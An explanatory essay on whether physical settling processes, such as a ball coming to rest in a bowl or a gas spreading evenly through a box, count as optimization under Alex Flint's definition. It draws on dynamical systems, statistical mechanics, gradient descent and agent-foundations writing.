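# Whether balls settling in bowls and gases reaching equilibrium count as optimization

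## The question and the definition that raises it

In ordinary use, optimization means making something as good as possible by some standard. Computer scientists define it exactly for mathematical problems. Since the late 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have also used the word for any process that brings the world into a small set of states it would probably not have reached otherwise.

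Two ordinary physical processes are difficult cases for the wider use of "optimization". A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. Gas released into a corner of a sealed box spreads until it fills the box evenly, whichever corner it started from. Each process reaches the same end from almost any starting point, even if someone disturbs it partway. But neither the ball nor the gas searches for anything or prefers one outcome to another, and many people feel that calling these processes optimization stretches the word to cover too much of physics.

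Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents, goals and optimization are), writes in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition has gained acceptance, though people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one. The entry on *Optimization* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this is discussed, last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in May 2026, describes the chess program Stockfish as more of an optimizer than a rolling ball. A 2026 question on the forum, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, received the answer that this is more or less an open research question, along with a rule of thumb that a thing is more optimizer-like the more reliably it converges on a target, whatever the starting conditions and obstacles. A ball in a bowl does rather well by that rule, as long as it stays in the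 bowl.

The most discussed version of the rule comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), one of the two essays the answer recommended.

### From algorithms to houses

In computer science, an optimization problem consists of an objective function, which assigns a number to every candidate solution, and a feasible region, which is the set of candidates to search. The task is to find the candidate with the lowest or highest number, depending on the problem. An optimization algorithm is a program that outputs that candidate or something close to it.

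Engineers also use the word "optimize" for objects and processes. They optimize a nail factory when they increase the number of nails it makes for a given cost of inputs. Flint wanted to know what the factory and the program have in common. His answer had to apply to matter as well as to mathematics, since a running program is a physical process.

His physical example is a team of people building a house. They are sealed in a chamber with materials, a blueprint, food, beds, a power source and enough reason to do the work. Everything in the chamber, including the people, can be treated as one physical system. Left alone, that system will move, under the ordinary laws of physics, towards a state that contains a house matching the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and takes down a wall, the builders will put up another the next day. But if someone scrambles the contents of the chamber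 thoroughly enough, the house won't be built because there will be no builders left.

None of this requires anyone to have written down an objective function, which is one reason to want a definition that doesn't rely on one. People in agent foundations have another reason. Dovetail argues that powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimize their surroundings, and that claim is hard to assess while nobody can say which physical systems are optimizing.

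### The definition, clause by clause

Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to evolve towards a target set of configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations.

A configuration is a state of the system, and the configuration space is the set of all states the system could be in, under a chosen description. A description of the ball might include only its position and velocity, or it might also include its shape, the shape of the bowl and the arrangement of every atom in both. The analyst chooses the description, and much of what follows depends on that choice.

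The target configuration set contains the states towards which the system tends. The word "target" is misleading because it suggests that someone is aiming, which Flint's definition doesn't require. The set may have a single member, like the lowest point of a smooth bowl, or a great many. For example, a tree grows towards its full size, but a full-grown tree can branch in countless ways, and all of them belong to the set.

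The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system moves toward the target, and it must be larger than the target set. Flint uses this condition to resolve a puzzle about bottle caps that Daniel Filan raised in 2018. A cap keeps water inside a bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny share of all possible arrangements, so under some definitions the cap would be an optimizer. Under Flint's definition it is not, because the water starts inside and nothing brings back a drop that gets out, so the basin is the same set as the target. Flint does not say how much larger the basin must be, which matters in borderline cases.

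"Tends" in the definition could mean that the system must reach the target set, which is a clear enough test, or only that it must get closer, which requires a measure of closeness that the definition doesn't supply.

A perturbation is a disturbance that moves the system to another state while the process runs. An optimizing system only has to withstand some kinds of perturbation. Flint gives two examples of systems that fail this requirement. A satellite that is nudged settles into a new orbit, with no tendency to return to the old one. If one of several billiard balls bouncing around a table is shifted, they all come to rest somewhere else.

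The satellite is a clear case, but whether the billiard table meets the definition depends on the target chosen. If the target is one particular arrangement of balls, the nudge ruins it, as Flint says. But if the target is "every ball at rest", friction brings the balls there from any start and after any nudge, and those states are a tiny fraction of all the table's possible states. The billiard table then meets the definition, for much the same reason as the ball in the bowl.

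### The square root of two

Flint's worked example is a program that computes √2 by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps downhill on an objective function. The objective function here is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive for every other real x. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program multiplies the slope at its current estimate by a small number called the step size, subtracts the result from the estimate, and repeats until the slope is practically zero.

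Flint starts at 1.0 with a step size of 0.001. The slope at 1.0 is −4, so the first step takes the estimate to 1.004 and the second to about 1.008. The full run takes over a thousand steps. The movement is easier to see with a step size of 0.05. The estimate then goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.3344, 1.3929, 1.4096, 1.4133 and 1.4140, approaching 1.41421...

If someone used a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a program as it runs, to overwrite the estimate with 2 when it had reached 1.3929, the program would recover. The slope at 2 is 16, and 0.05 times 16 is 0.8, so the next estimate would be 1.2. The program has already passed through that value, so it would repeat its earlier path through 1.3344 and 1.3929 and so on up to √2. The interference would add a few steps but wouldn't change where the program ended. Most software doesn't recover like this. Overwriting a variable in the middle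 of a web server's work would likely cause a crash or a wrong answer.

In Flint's terms, the target configuration set is the state in which the stored estimate equals √2, and the basin consists of the states with other estimates in that slot. He includes every number the computer can represent in the basin, which is too many. The objective function has a second minimum at −√2, and an estimate of −2 ends up there. At exactly 0 the gradient is zero, so the program halts at once with the wrong answer. With Flint's step size, an estimate of 100 jumps to about −3,900, and the next step overshoots to more than 200 million. The basin for √2 is roughly the positive numbers up to about 15. The example still works, because a basin only has to be larger than its target, but the error shows how easy it is to overestimate a basin without checking its edges.

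Some optimization algorithms also lack this kind of robustness. The same problem can be solved with school algebra, by setting the slope to zero, solving for x and discarding the roots that don't fit. A program that did this would solve the optimization problem, but it would have no gradual approach to disturb, and it would not correct its answer if someone overwrote it afterwards. So Flint's concept covers some physical processes that computer scientists wouldn't call algorithms, but doesn't easily fit some recognized optimization algorithms.

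### A ball in a valley, and the missing optimizer

Flint himself applies the definition to a ball in a valley and counts it as an optimizing system. The ball ends at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone pushes or moves it on the way. On his scale of robustness the system is weak, because it tolerates changes in the ball's position and velocity but not much else. If the ball were turned into a cube, for instance, it would stay where it was.

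Many readers will want to ask whether the ball, the slope or gravity is doing the optimizing in that valley. Flint thinks the question rests on a mistake, which is why he defines optimizing systems and leaves "optimizer" undefined. An optimizer would be a part of the system that optimizes another part. Some systems can be divided this way. When a robot carries a vase across a room, the robot is the engine of optimization and the vase is its object. But a growing tree has no such division. Even its DNA, which may look like the optimizer, does nothing without the cell machinery around it and the roots and leaves that feed the cell, which together make up the tree.

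Filan also asked whether the liver is an optimizer for a person's income, since a person without a working liver earns no money. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together are an optimizing system, that the liver is a necessary part of it, and that there is no further fact about whether the liver is the part that "really" does the optimizing. He compares the question to looking at a planet circling a star and asking which of the two is doing the orbiting.

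Dovetail takes a similar view but goes a little further. In *Optimizer*, the group suggests comparing two states of a system that differ only in one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, that is good evidence for crediting the region with the optimization, though the group doubts that the test is sufficient. The test works as hoped for the robot, because the vase stays put if the robot is removed. The result for the ball is odd. If only the bowl is changed, by turning it upside down, the ball no longer ends at the centre, so the bowl gets the credit.

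Some of the resistance to Flint's verdict probably comes from reading it as a claim that the ball is an optimizer. The verdict is that the ball and valley together form an optimizing system, which doesn't imply that the ball is trying to do anything. Dovetail's *Optimization* makes this distinction by contrasting a ball rolling into a valley with agents, which are "trying" to make the changes they make. The remaining objection is over whether a concept that includes the ball should still be called optimization.

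### Attractors

Mathematicians were describing this behaviour in terms of attractors long before 2020. An attractor is a set of states that a system evolves towards from a wide range of starting states, and stays close to after a slight disturbance. A pendulum swinging in air has an attractor, which is hanging straight down at rest, but an ideal pendulum without friction swings for ever and has none.

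Flint acknowledges that an optimizing system is very nearly a dynamical system (one whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule) with one or more attractors. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, went further in her review of the essay. She found the definition not especially novel and its last clause, about perturbations, redundant. A perturbation moves the system to another state. If that state is in the basin, the system will by definition head for the target, and if it is outside, the system need not. Flint had also wondered whether dynamical systems theory deals with systems that converge along only some dimensions, and Kosoy replied that this is entirely standard. She thought the definition lacked learning.

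She is right that the perturbation clause adds nothing, provided the configuration space includes everything that the disturbance changes. If someone describes the system by the ball's position alone and then dents the bowl, they have changed something the description leaves out, and the ball may not reach the old target. But dropping the clause makes it harder to exclude the ball and the gas. Without a separate perturbation test, a physical process needs only an attractor with a basin larger than the attractor itself to count as an optimizing system, and a marble in a bowl is a textbook illustration of an attractor.

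### Words for the gas

In statistical physics, a microstate of a gas specifies where every molecule is and how it is moving. A macrostate is a coarser description, such as the share of the molecules in the left half of the box, and many microstates fit the same macrostate. If the gas has four molecules and we record only which half each is in, there are sixteen arrangements. One has all four on the left, and six have two on each side.

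Entropy measures how many microstates fit a macrostate, on a logarithmic scale. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates and k is a constant that fixes the units. The even split of the four molecules therefore has a higher entropy than the lopsided arrangement, and the difference is enormous for the number of molecules in a real box. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings; Flint calls such a system "closed".

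When Flint writes "configuration", he could mean either a microstate or a macrostate, and the choice is critical for the gas. "Evenly spread" looks like a small target if we count macrostates, since it is only one of many, but hardly like a target at all if we count microstates, since nearly all the microstates of the box fit it. Flint counts microstates when he considers the universe as a whole, and concludes that it is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

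## How a ball settles and a gas spreads out

Both sides of the argument accept the standard physics of the ball and the gas. That physics explains why the ball converges on one state under a coarse description but does not converge under a complete one.

### The ball's equation of motion

The simplest model has the ball moving along a single line through the middle of the bowl, with x as its distance from the lowest point. Its motion obeys

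m x'' + γ x' + U'(x) = 0

Here m is the ball's mass, x' is its velocity (also written v) and x'' is its acceleration. U(x) is the ball's potential energy at x, due to its height. U'(x) is the slope of that energy, and the downhill force is −U'(x). The constant γ sets the strength of friction, which in this model is proportional to speed and opposes the motion. The model leaves out the ball's spin and the stickiness that stops a real ball slightly short of the bottom, but neither matters much here.

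The ball's total energy is ½mv² + U(x), which changes at the rate v(m x'' + U'(x)). By the equation of motion, the bracket equals −γv, so the rate is −γv². Since v² is never negative, the ball loses energy whenever it moves and never gains any. The loss pauses at the top of each swing, where the ball is momentarily still, but the slope then sets it moving again. The loss can stop for good only where the ball is still and the surface is level.

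França, Sulam and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Symplectic and Relativistic Optimization*, make the same argument for a family of systems with friction. They study these systems because some machine-learning algorithms imitate them. They describe the energy as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises along any path, and every path tends to a point where the slope and the velocity are both zero. In a smooth bowl, the only such point is the bottom. On bumpier ground, it could be the bottom of any of several dips, or the top of a crest if the ball was balanced there perfectly.

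Suppose the ball weighs 10 g, the bowl is 20 cm across and 10 cm deep, and γ/m is 1 per second. If the potential energy grows with the square of the distance from the centre, the ball swings back and forth a little over twice a second, and its swings shrink by about 39% every second. Four seconds after someone releases it from the rim, it swings only about 1.4 cm to either side. Someone then flicks it as it passes the bottom, so that it moves off at 1 metre per second. The ball now has 0.005 joules of energy, about half what it started with, and it swings out to about 7 cm. The swings shrink at the same rate as before, and about 13 seconds after the flick they fit inside a patch 0.2 mm wide.

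The ball reaches that patch about 17 seconds after its release, compared with about 14 seconds without the flick. A flick much faster than 1.4 metres per second would have sent the ball over the rim and out of the basin of attraction.

### Many starting states at once

A basin is a set of starting states, so one trajectory can't show how the whole basin behaves. We can plot the ball's position on the horizontal axis of a graph and its velocity on the vertical axis. In this simple model, each point is a complete state of the ball, and a patch of points is a range of possible starting states. Physicists call this kind of graph phase space, though they usually plot momentum (mass times velocity) instead of velocity. As time passes, every point in the patch moves and the patch changes shape.

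In any short interval, points with the same velocity all move sideways by the same distance, so each horizontal row of the patch slides along without changing its length. Points at the same position all get the same push from the slope, so each vertical column slides up or down without changing its height. These two movements leave the patch's area unchanged, but friction also reduces every velocity by the same small fraction, which squashes the patch towards the horizontal axis. Over a time t, these reductions multiply the area by exp(−γt/m).

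França and colleagues show that the exponent grows with the number of directions the object can move in. For a ball free to roll anywhere in the bowl, the factor is exp(−2γt/m), and the "area" is a four-dimensional volume. In the example of a ball moving along one line, roughly a millionth of the original area remains after 14 seconds of friction.

*Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) defines a dissipative system as one whose phase-space volume continuously shrinks in this way. Shrinkage alone would not guarantee that all the starting states end up together, because a patch of them can lose nearly all its area by stretching into a long, thin thread. The ball's steady loss of energy rules that out. *Scale Symmetry and Friction* (2021) treats the damped oscillator, which is the ball in its square-law bowl. Its phase-space volume contracts because friction brings every oscillator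 to the same resting point.

If γ is zero, the factor is 1, so the patch keeps its area, though it may turn, stretch and bend. This is Liouville's theorem, which holds for any system that obeys Hamilton's equations, which describe classical systems where a single energy function determines all the motion. *Liouville's theorem and the second law*, a post on LessWrong, proves it by following a tiny rectangle in phase space for an instant. One side grows by the same fraction as the other shrinks, so the area doesn't change.

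A ball without friction therefore never settles. If someone releases it at the rim, it rolls to the opposite rim and back forever. It passes through the bottom twice in each full swing, always at full speed. A flick puts it into a larger or smaller swing, which it then keeps, much as Flint's satellite keeps its new orbit. So the ball and bowl need friction, as well as the bowl's shape, to be an optimizing system.

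### What the friction term leaves out

When friction slows a sliding object to a stop, both the object and the surface get warmer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dissipative Forces* describes this as a change from coherent motion, in which all the object's molecules travel together, to random motion of the molecules in both materials. Friction is an outside force that removes energy from the system if the system is the object alone, but if the system includes the surface, the energy has only moved from one part to another.

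Physicists can derive the friction term from frictionless mechanics. *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025) starts with an object attached to many tiny oscillators, each a mass on a spring. Each oscillator obeys a simple, reversible equation whose exact solution depends on how the oscillator was moving at the start and on the object's entire motion since then. Nobody knows all of these initial motions, so the derivation treats them as random. Substituting the solutions into the object's own equation produces a drag proportional to velocity and a random force. The result is the Langevin equation, the standard description of a body jostled by molecules. The paper describes several of the steps as contrived and hard to make rigorous.

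The ball's equation leaves out the random force because the force is so weak. At room temperature it makes the 10 g ball jitter about the bottom by roughly 0.05 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. Because of this force, the patch of possible states stops shrinking when it is about as wide as the jitter, rather than shrinking without limit as the factor exp(−γt/m) alone would suggest.

Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024), in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, describe a simulation in which a heavy piston settles without friction. The piston closes one end of a pipe full of particles, and a constant force pushes it inwards. The particles bounce off the piston and the walls but not off one another. When released far from its balancing point, the piston oscillates for a while and then stays near that point. With only a few particles, it never settles, because its fluctuations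 are as large as its average displacement. The equations are the same in both cases, but the piston settles only when there are enough particles to take up its energy.

### Two starts, one resting place

At the molecular level, the ball, the bowl and the surrounding air together obey reversible mechanics. If they are isolated, Liouville's theorem applies to them, so a region of their complete phase space keeps its volume as it evolves. Two different microstates also never become the same microstate. The ball can still end up in the same place from every start because the differences between the starts survive in the molecules. A ball released on the left and one released on the right both end at the bottom, but they leave the molecules of the bowl moving in slightly different ways.

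John Norton, a philosopher of physics, studies an equivalent problem in computer memory. Erasing a memory cell returns it to a standard state whichever state it was in before, which looks like a many-to-one process. Norton (2025) points out in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* that reversible mechanics rules out a many-to-one process for the exact states of the cell and its environment together. He calls an erasure "weak" if the environment's final state depends on what the cell held.

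Norton's illustration uses a single molecule in a box, trapped to the left or right of a central partition. Someone then turns the box ninety degrees. If only the molecule's horizontal position counts as the system, and its vertical position as part of the environment, the turn erases the memory, because both starting states now give the same range of horizontal positions. But the vertical position still shows which side the molecule was on. A ball settling in a bowl also leaves a record of where it started, but the record is spread over so many more hidden variables that no one could hope to read it.

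If someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule in the ball, bowl and air at once, the heat would turn back into the ball's motion, and the ball would roll back up to its starting place. Baldovin and colleagues report that in early simulations of colliding disks, the program reversed all the disks' velocities partway through, and the disks returned to their original arrangement. If the reversal contained an error, they did not return to it.

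### The ball's entropy budget

We can compare how much the ball's own state narrows with how much disorder the process creates. A 10 g ball that drops 10 cm releases 0.01 × 9.81 × 0.1 joules, or about 0.0098 J, as heat. That would warm a 100 g steel bowl by about 0.0002 °C.

Adding heat to something at a steady temperature raises its entropy by the heat divided by the temperature in kelvin. In a warm room at 300 K, the 0.0098 J of heat from the ball's fall adds about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ joules per kelvin. One bit of entropy, which doubles the number of microstates, is k ln 2 (k is Boltzmann's constant), or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. The fall therefore adds about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits.

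The ball's position narrows much less. At first the ball could be anywhere in a bowl 20 cm across, and at the end it is somewhere in a patch 0.2 mm across. The width shrinks by a factor of 1,000 in each of two horizontal directions, so the area shrinks by a factor of a million. A million is about 2²⁰, so the position narrows by about 20 bits. Including the ball's velocity would add a few tens of bits at most, if the velocities narrowed by a similar factor.

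In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), IBM physicist Charles Bennett explains why narrowing one part of a system must raise entropy elsewhere. Reversible laws conserve fine-grained entropy, which takes account of every detail of the microstates, so if the entropy of some variables falls, the entropy of the others has to rise by at least as much. For a computer's memory this is Landauer's principle, and the minimum increase is k ln 2 for each bit erased. By this reasoning, 20 bits of narrowing would add at least 20 bits of entropy to the bowl and air.

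Norton disagrees with part of this. He thinks talk of information has mostly confused the subject, and he finds no minimum entropy production for weak erasure, where traces of the starting state remain in the environment. The disagreement hardly matters for the ball, which produces more than 10¹⁷ times the 20 or so bits of entropy in dispute.

The imbalance also explains why the ball stays at the bottom. The laws of mechanics allow the molecules to push together by chance and throw the ball back to the rim. But there are so many more ways to spread the energy among the molecules than to concentrate it in the ball that the chance of finding it all back there is about one in 2 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁸.

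### A gas in two chambers

A gas has nothing like a bowl to push its molecules towards an even spread, and in a thin gas most of them are too far apart at any moment to affect one another much. The standard explanation of why the gas still evens out uses a model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised in 1907 while examining Boltzmann's account of how gases reach equilibrium.

The model has two chambers and a fixed number of molecules, N. At each step, one molecule, picked uniformly at random, moves to the other chamber. Suppose all 100 molecules start on the left. The first move must be to the right. If 75 are on the left at some later step, the next move has a 75% chance of being to the right and a 25% chance of being to the left.

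In general, with n molecules on the left, the expected change in n at the next step is 1 − 2n/N. For 100 molecules this means that the expected excess over 50 shrinks by 2% at each step. Baldovin and colleagues give the formula for the expected number on the left after t steps:

(N/2) × [1 + (1 − 2/N)ᵗ]

The expected number of molecules on the left falls from 100 to about 91 after ten steps, 68 after fifty, 57 after a hundred and 51 after two hundred. Individual runs vary, and the formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of just under 5 at the hundredth step, so most runs would then have between 52 and 62 molecules on the left.

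Suppose someone disturbs the evenly spread gas by moving molecules back until 80 are on the left. The next move has an 80% chance of being to the right. The expected number on the left falls to about 61 after 50 steps and about 54 after 100. Each molecule has the same 1% chance of moving at each step, wherever it and the others are, so no molecule has any tendency to move towards the emptier chamber. The even split returns only because the fuller chamber has more molecules that can leave.

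If we record only the number of molecules on the left, though, the gas behaves much like a ball in a bowl. Godrèche and Luck, in *Nonequilibrium dynamics of urn models*, credit Kohlrausch and Schrödinger with noticing that this number behaves like the position of a walker who takes random steps with a bias towards the middle that grows stronger the further out the walker is. A ball in syrup thick enough to stop it swinging would approach the bottom of a parabolic bowl along the same kind of curve. But the walker's bias comes entirely from how many molecules are on each side, not from a physical slope.

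A small change to the rule removes the tendency towards an even split. Godrèche and Luck describe a variant called the Monkey urn model, in which each step picks a chamber at random and moves one molecule out of it if it has any. A crowded chamber is therefore no more likely to lose a molecule than a sparse one. In the long run every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, with a probability of 1 in 101, and a gas pushed to 80–20 doesn't drift back towards 50–50 in particular. Molecules still move at random in this variant, so random movement alone doesn't explain the even split. In the Ehrenfest model, the split evens out because each molecule has an equal and independent chance of moving, which makes every arrangement of the individual molecules equally likely in the long run, and most of those arrangements are close to even.

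Real molecules don't move by random draw, and a system can settle without randomness in its rule. Baldovin and colleagues show this with Kac's ring, a model with no randomness once it has started. Black and white counters sit around a ring and all move one place clockwise at each step, changing colour whenever they cross one of a set of marked edges. With a large ring and randomly placed marks, the share of white counters reaches a nearly steady value within a few steps. But the rule is reversible, and after two full turns every counter has crossed every mark twice, so the ring returns to its starting state.

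A real isolated gas also obeys Liouville's theorem, so its possible microstates, like those of the ball, bowl and air, don't gather into a smaller region of phase space. Norton describes a compressed gas expanding into an empty chamber. The region of phase space it started with keeps its volume but stretches into tangled tendrils that reach every part of the phase space now open to the gas. To anyone who can't follow the tendrils, the region seems to fill all of that space, and the entropy they would calculate goes up. Baldovin and colleagues make the same distinction using two definitions of entropy. Boltzmann's entropy, which describes a single gas coarsely, rises as the gas spreads, while the Gibbs entropy, which uses the exact probabilities of all the microstates, stays constant.

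### Fluctuations and returns

The gas never stays at an even split. In the Ehrenfest model with 100 molecules, the number on the left fluctuates around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and it is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. The standard deviation grows only as the square root of the number of molecules, so for a container with 10²² molecules it is about 5 × 10¹⁰. That is one part in a hundred billion of the number in each half, which is too small for an ordinary pressure gauge to detect.

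Very occasionally, the wandering takes the gas all the way back. Mark Kac proved that an Ehrenfest model with N molecules takes an average of 2ᴺ steps to return to having every molecule on the left. Baldovin and colleagues note that with three molecules this is only eight steps, so anyone watching would see it happen often. With 100 molecules it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or 4 × 10²² years at one step a second. *A commented translation of Boltzmann's work, "Ueber die sogenannte H-Curve"* (2025) gives about 3.4 × 10²⁹³ years for 1,000 molecules at the same pace.

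*Recurrence Times for the Ehrenfest Model* cites Kac's observation that the standard deviation of the return time is about as large as the average, so a huge average doesn't prove that an early return is unlikely. If all 100 molecules start on the left, for example, the first step moves one to the right, and there is a 1% chance that the second step moves the same one back. Once the gas has spread out, though, it will almost certainly take an enormous time to return to its starting arrangement.

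A similar result holds for real mechanical systems. In 1890 Henri Poincaré showed that an isolated system confined to a limited region of phase space will, from almost any starting state, eventually return arbitrarily close to that state. This applies to the ball as well as the gas, provided that the system includes the bowl and air and is isolated from everything else. After an extremely long time, heat in the bowl and air would push the ball back up the side. The damped equation can't produce this return because it removes energy from the ball but leaves out the bowl and air that absorb it.

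Flint raises a related difficulty in *The ground of optimization*. If any of his examples is sealed in a chamber for long enough, the power runs out, the materials break down, and the chamber ends up full of uniform gas, whether it first held a tree or a team of builders. In that sense, he says, there are no optimizing systems at all. He doesn't find this very troubling, and suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system tends towards its target up to some time T. A time limit would also deal with Poincaré's returns. The ball settles in about 14 seconds and the 100-molecule gas in a few hundred steps, and both then stay put, apart from small fluctuations, up to any T that a person could wait for.

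## The argument for counting them and the charge that it admits too much

Hardly anyone objects to saying that a computer optimizes when it runs gradient descent, the method Flint's program uses to find √2. A ball with enough friction follows the same rule, so it seems arbitrary to say that the computer is optimizing but the ball isn't.

### A ball in syrup

Suppose the bowl is full of thick syrup. In the ball's equation of motion, m x'' + γ x' + U'(x) = 0, the friction constant γ is now very large. The drag almost balances the downhill push, so the ball barely accelerates and the term m x'' is too small to matter. Without that term, the equation becomes

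γ x' = −U'(x)

and the ball creeps downhill at a speed proportional to the slope. The 10 g ball in the earlier example would need about 28 times as much friction just to stop swinging, and a good deal more for this equation to be accurate.

A computer can follow the ball by moving it in short jumps. In a short time h, the ball moves by about h times its velocity, which is −(h/γ)U'(x). If we write η for h/γ and x(n) for the position after n jumps, we get

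x(n+1) = x(n) − ηU'(x(n))

This is gradient descent, with η as the step size and the ball's energy as the objective function. *Corner Gradient Descent* (Yarotsky, 2026) presents this rule as the basic algorithm for training neural networks. There, the objective function is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are.

The match is exact only for infinitely short steps. Suppose a bead in syrup has energy (x² − 2)² at position x, the same function as the objective in Flint's program, and γ is 1. The bead and the program both start at 1. With a step size of 0.05, the program's next four estimates are 1.2, 1.3344, 1.3929 and 1.4096, while the bead is at about 1.175, 1.290, 1.354 and 1.386 at the same moments. The bead lags because it slows continuously as the slope gets gentler, whereas the program uses the slope from the start of each step throughout that step. With Flint's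 step size of 0.001, the two differ by less than 0.00001 after the first step.

The bead is more robust than the program by Flint's own standard. The program overshoots badly if it starts too far from √2, but the bead can't jump, so it slides down to √2 from any positive starting point.

If the ball has momentum, the computer also has to keep track of how it was moving. Replacing the velocity and acceleration in the full equation with differences between successive positions gives

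x(n+1) = x(n) + β(x(n) − x(n−1)) − αU'(x(n))

where β is 1 − γh/m and α is h²/m. The middle term repeats a fraction β of the previous jump, much as a rolling ball carries on in the direction it was going. For the 10 g ball without syrup, in jumps of a hundredth of a second, β is 0.99. The mathematician Boris Polyak published this rule as an optimization method in 1964, and people still call it the heavy-ball method. Yarotsky presents it as a way to speed up gradient descent.

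The gas follows the simpler rule, at least on average. In the Ehrenfest model with 100 molecules, the expected excess shrinks by 2% at each step, which is gradient descent with a step size of 0.02 on half the square of the excess.

The shared equation implies that the ball optimizes only if we also assume that the material makes no difference. A process that counts as optimization in silicon should then also count in steel and syrup. Flint works on this assumption. He describes even a computer running gradient descent by the arrangement of its atoms, so he is comparing one physical system with another.

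Anyone who wants to count the computer as optimizing but exclude the ball has to find some other difference between them. For example, the computer stores its objective function in a form that a programmer can replace, and somebody wrote the program for a purpose. But if the distinction depends on a difference like these, convergence on a target is not enough to make something optimization, even in the computer's case.

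### Engineers who copy the ball

Some engineers have taken the likeness literally. In *Navigating loss manifolds via rigid body dynamics*, Belgoumri, Hacid and colleagues (2025) designed a training method for neural networks that simulates a ball of a chosen size. They treat the loss as a landscape, in which the network's settings are the horizontal position and the loss is the height. Ordinary gradient descent behaves like a ball the size of a point, which can fall into even the narrowest dip. A larger ball can't reach the bottom of a dip too narrow for it. At each step, the program pushes the ball's centre downhill, finds the nearest point on the landscape and rests the ball there.

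Belgoumri and colleagues tried the method on a bowl-shaped function with 1,000 small dips placed randomly around the middle. Ordinary gradient descent got stuck in a dip, and so did balls with a radius of 3 or less. Balls with a radius of 4 or more crossed the dips and eventually found the basin of the lowest point, though their paths looked chaotic. The method is slow because each step requires a smaller optimization to find where the ball touches the surface. It was also tested only on simple functions, so the paper shows that engineers find the ball worth copying but doesn't yet establish that this is a good way to train a large network.

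Other engineers build hardware that does the settling physically. An Ising machine contains many elements that can each be in one of two states. Its operators set the connections between the elements so that the energy is lowest when the pattern of states solves their problem. Suppose they want to divide weights of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 kg into two piles of equal weight. Each weight has an element whose state represents the pile it is in, and the energy is the square of the difference in weight between the piles. The energy is zero when one pile holds the 7 and 8 kg weights and the other holds the rest. In the simplest designs, the elements lose energy until they settle, and the operators read off the answer. The machine may settle in a state that doesn't have the lowest energy, just as a ball on bumpy ground may stop in a dip that isn't the deepest. The company D-Wave sells machines that use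 a quantum version of the idea.

### Being useful for optimization

A process isn't necessarily optimizing just because engineers can use it to optimize. People use stones to hammer in tent pegs, but a stone lying in a field isn't hammering anything. Perhaps only the engineers optimize, using the ball and the Ising machine as tools.

The stone is a weak comparison, though, because it does nothing to a peg until someone swings it. A soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into a shape whose area any slight change would increase, whether or not anyone has a use for that shape. The architect Frei Otto used soap films to find shapes for tent roofs, but the film in a child's bubble wand settles in the same way. A floating log is a closer comparison. People can use it as a raft because it floats, and it would float without them. Otto could likewise use the film because it already tended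 to settle into those shapes.

But it was Otto who wanted those shapes. Nothing in the film makes a smaller area better than a larger one. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page by Dovetail, describes optimization using an ordering of a system's states. It warns that such a system may contain no optimizer, and therefore "no one" to say which states are better.

The step from "can be used to optimize" to "is optimizing" works if optimizing means converging on a target, as it does for Flint, but not if it means making something better by somebody's standard, which is closer to ordinary use. However, excluding the ball because nobody cares where it ends up would also exclude a run of gradient descent that someone started and then forgot about. Most people would still say that the program was optimizing, even though nobody will ever read its answer.

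### Ashby and Dovetail accept the conclusion

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, made a similar claim about machines in general. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) observed that systems generally go to equilibrium. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that goes to equilibrium passes from a larger set of states to a smaller set. It leaves some states and stays in others, and Ashby regarded this as selection in a purely objective sense. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his conclusion: "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection."

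To illustrate his idea, suppose a counter can hold any whole number from 0 to 9, and at each step it halves the number and rounds down. After one step it can only hold a number from 0 to 4, so five of the ten possibilities remain. Three remain after two steps, and two after three steps. After four steps the counter must be at 0, where it stays.

The counter's possible values narrow because its rule can turn different numbers into the same one, as when 8 and 9 both become 4. Reversible mechanics never merges two states like this, so Ashby's argument applies to the ball only if the description leaves out the molecules of the bowl and air. Ashby also used his terms broadly. He concluded from the same argument that every isolated system obeying fixed laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments, but the counter stuck at 0 is an organism only in a very weak sense. His word "selection"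 is easier to defend than "optimization" because it doesn't imply that the remaining states are better than the ones that have gone.

*Defining optimization* says that Dovetail tends to "bite this bullet" and treat attractors as optimizers, although not very interesting ones. People mostly care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and a marble in a bowl is none of these. Dovetail considers agents the more interesting optimizers. Alex Altair explains in *About this wiki* that he wrote these pages and that readers should take their statements about optimization as opinion.

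Altair counts so many systems as optimizers because he regards agents as a special kind of optimizer and thinks they will be easier to understand once the broader class is clear. He accepts that a solar flare would probably count too. His position is consistent, but it will only persuade people who think that agents and marbles have something important in common.

### Leaves, rocks and a starving animal

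Critics see these results as a reason to reject Flint's definition. They point out that things settle, cool, dry out and wear down everywhere, and that the definition seems to count them all as optimizing systems. They say a concept that covers nearly everything is useless. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had a similar worry about definitions of goal-directed behaviour.

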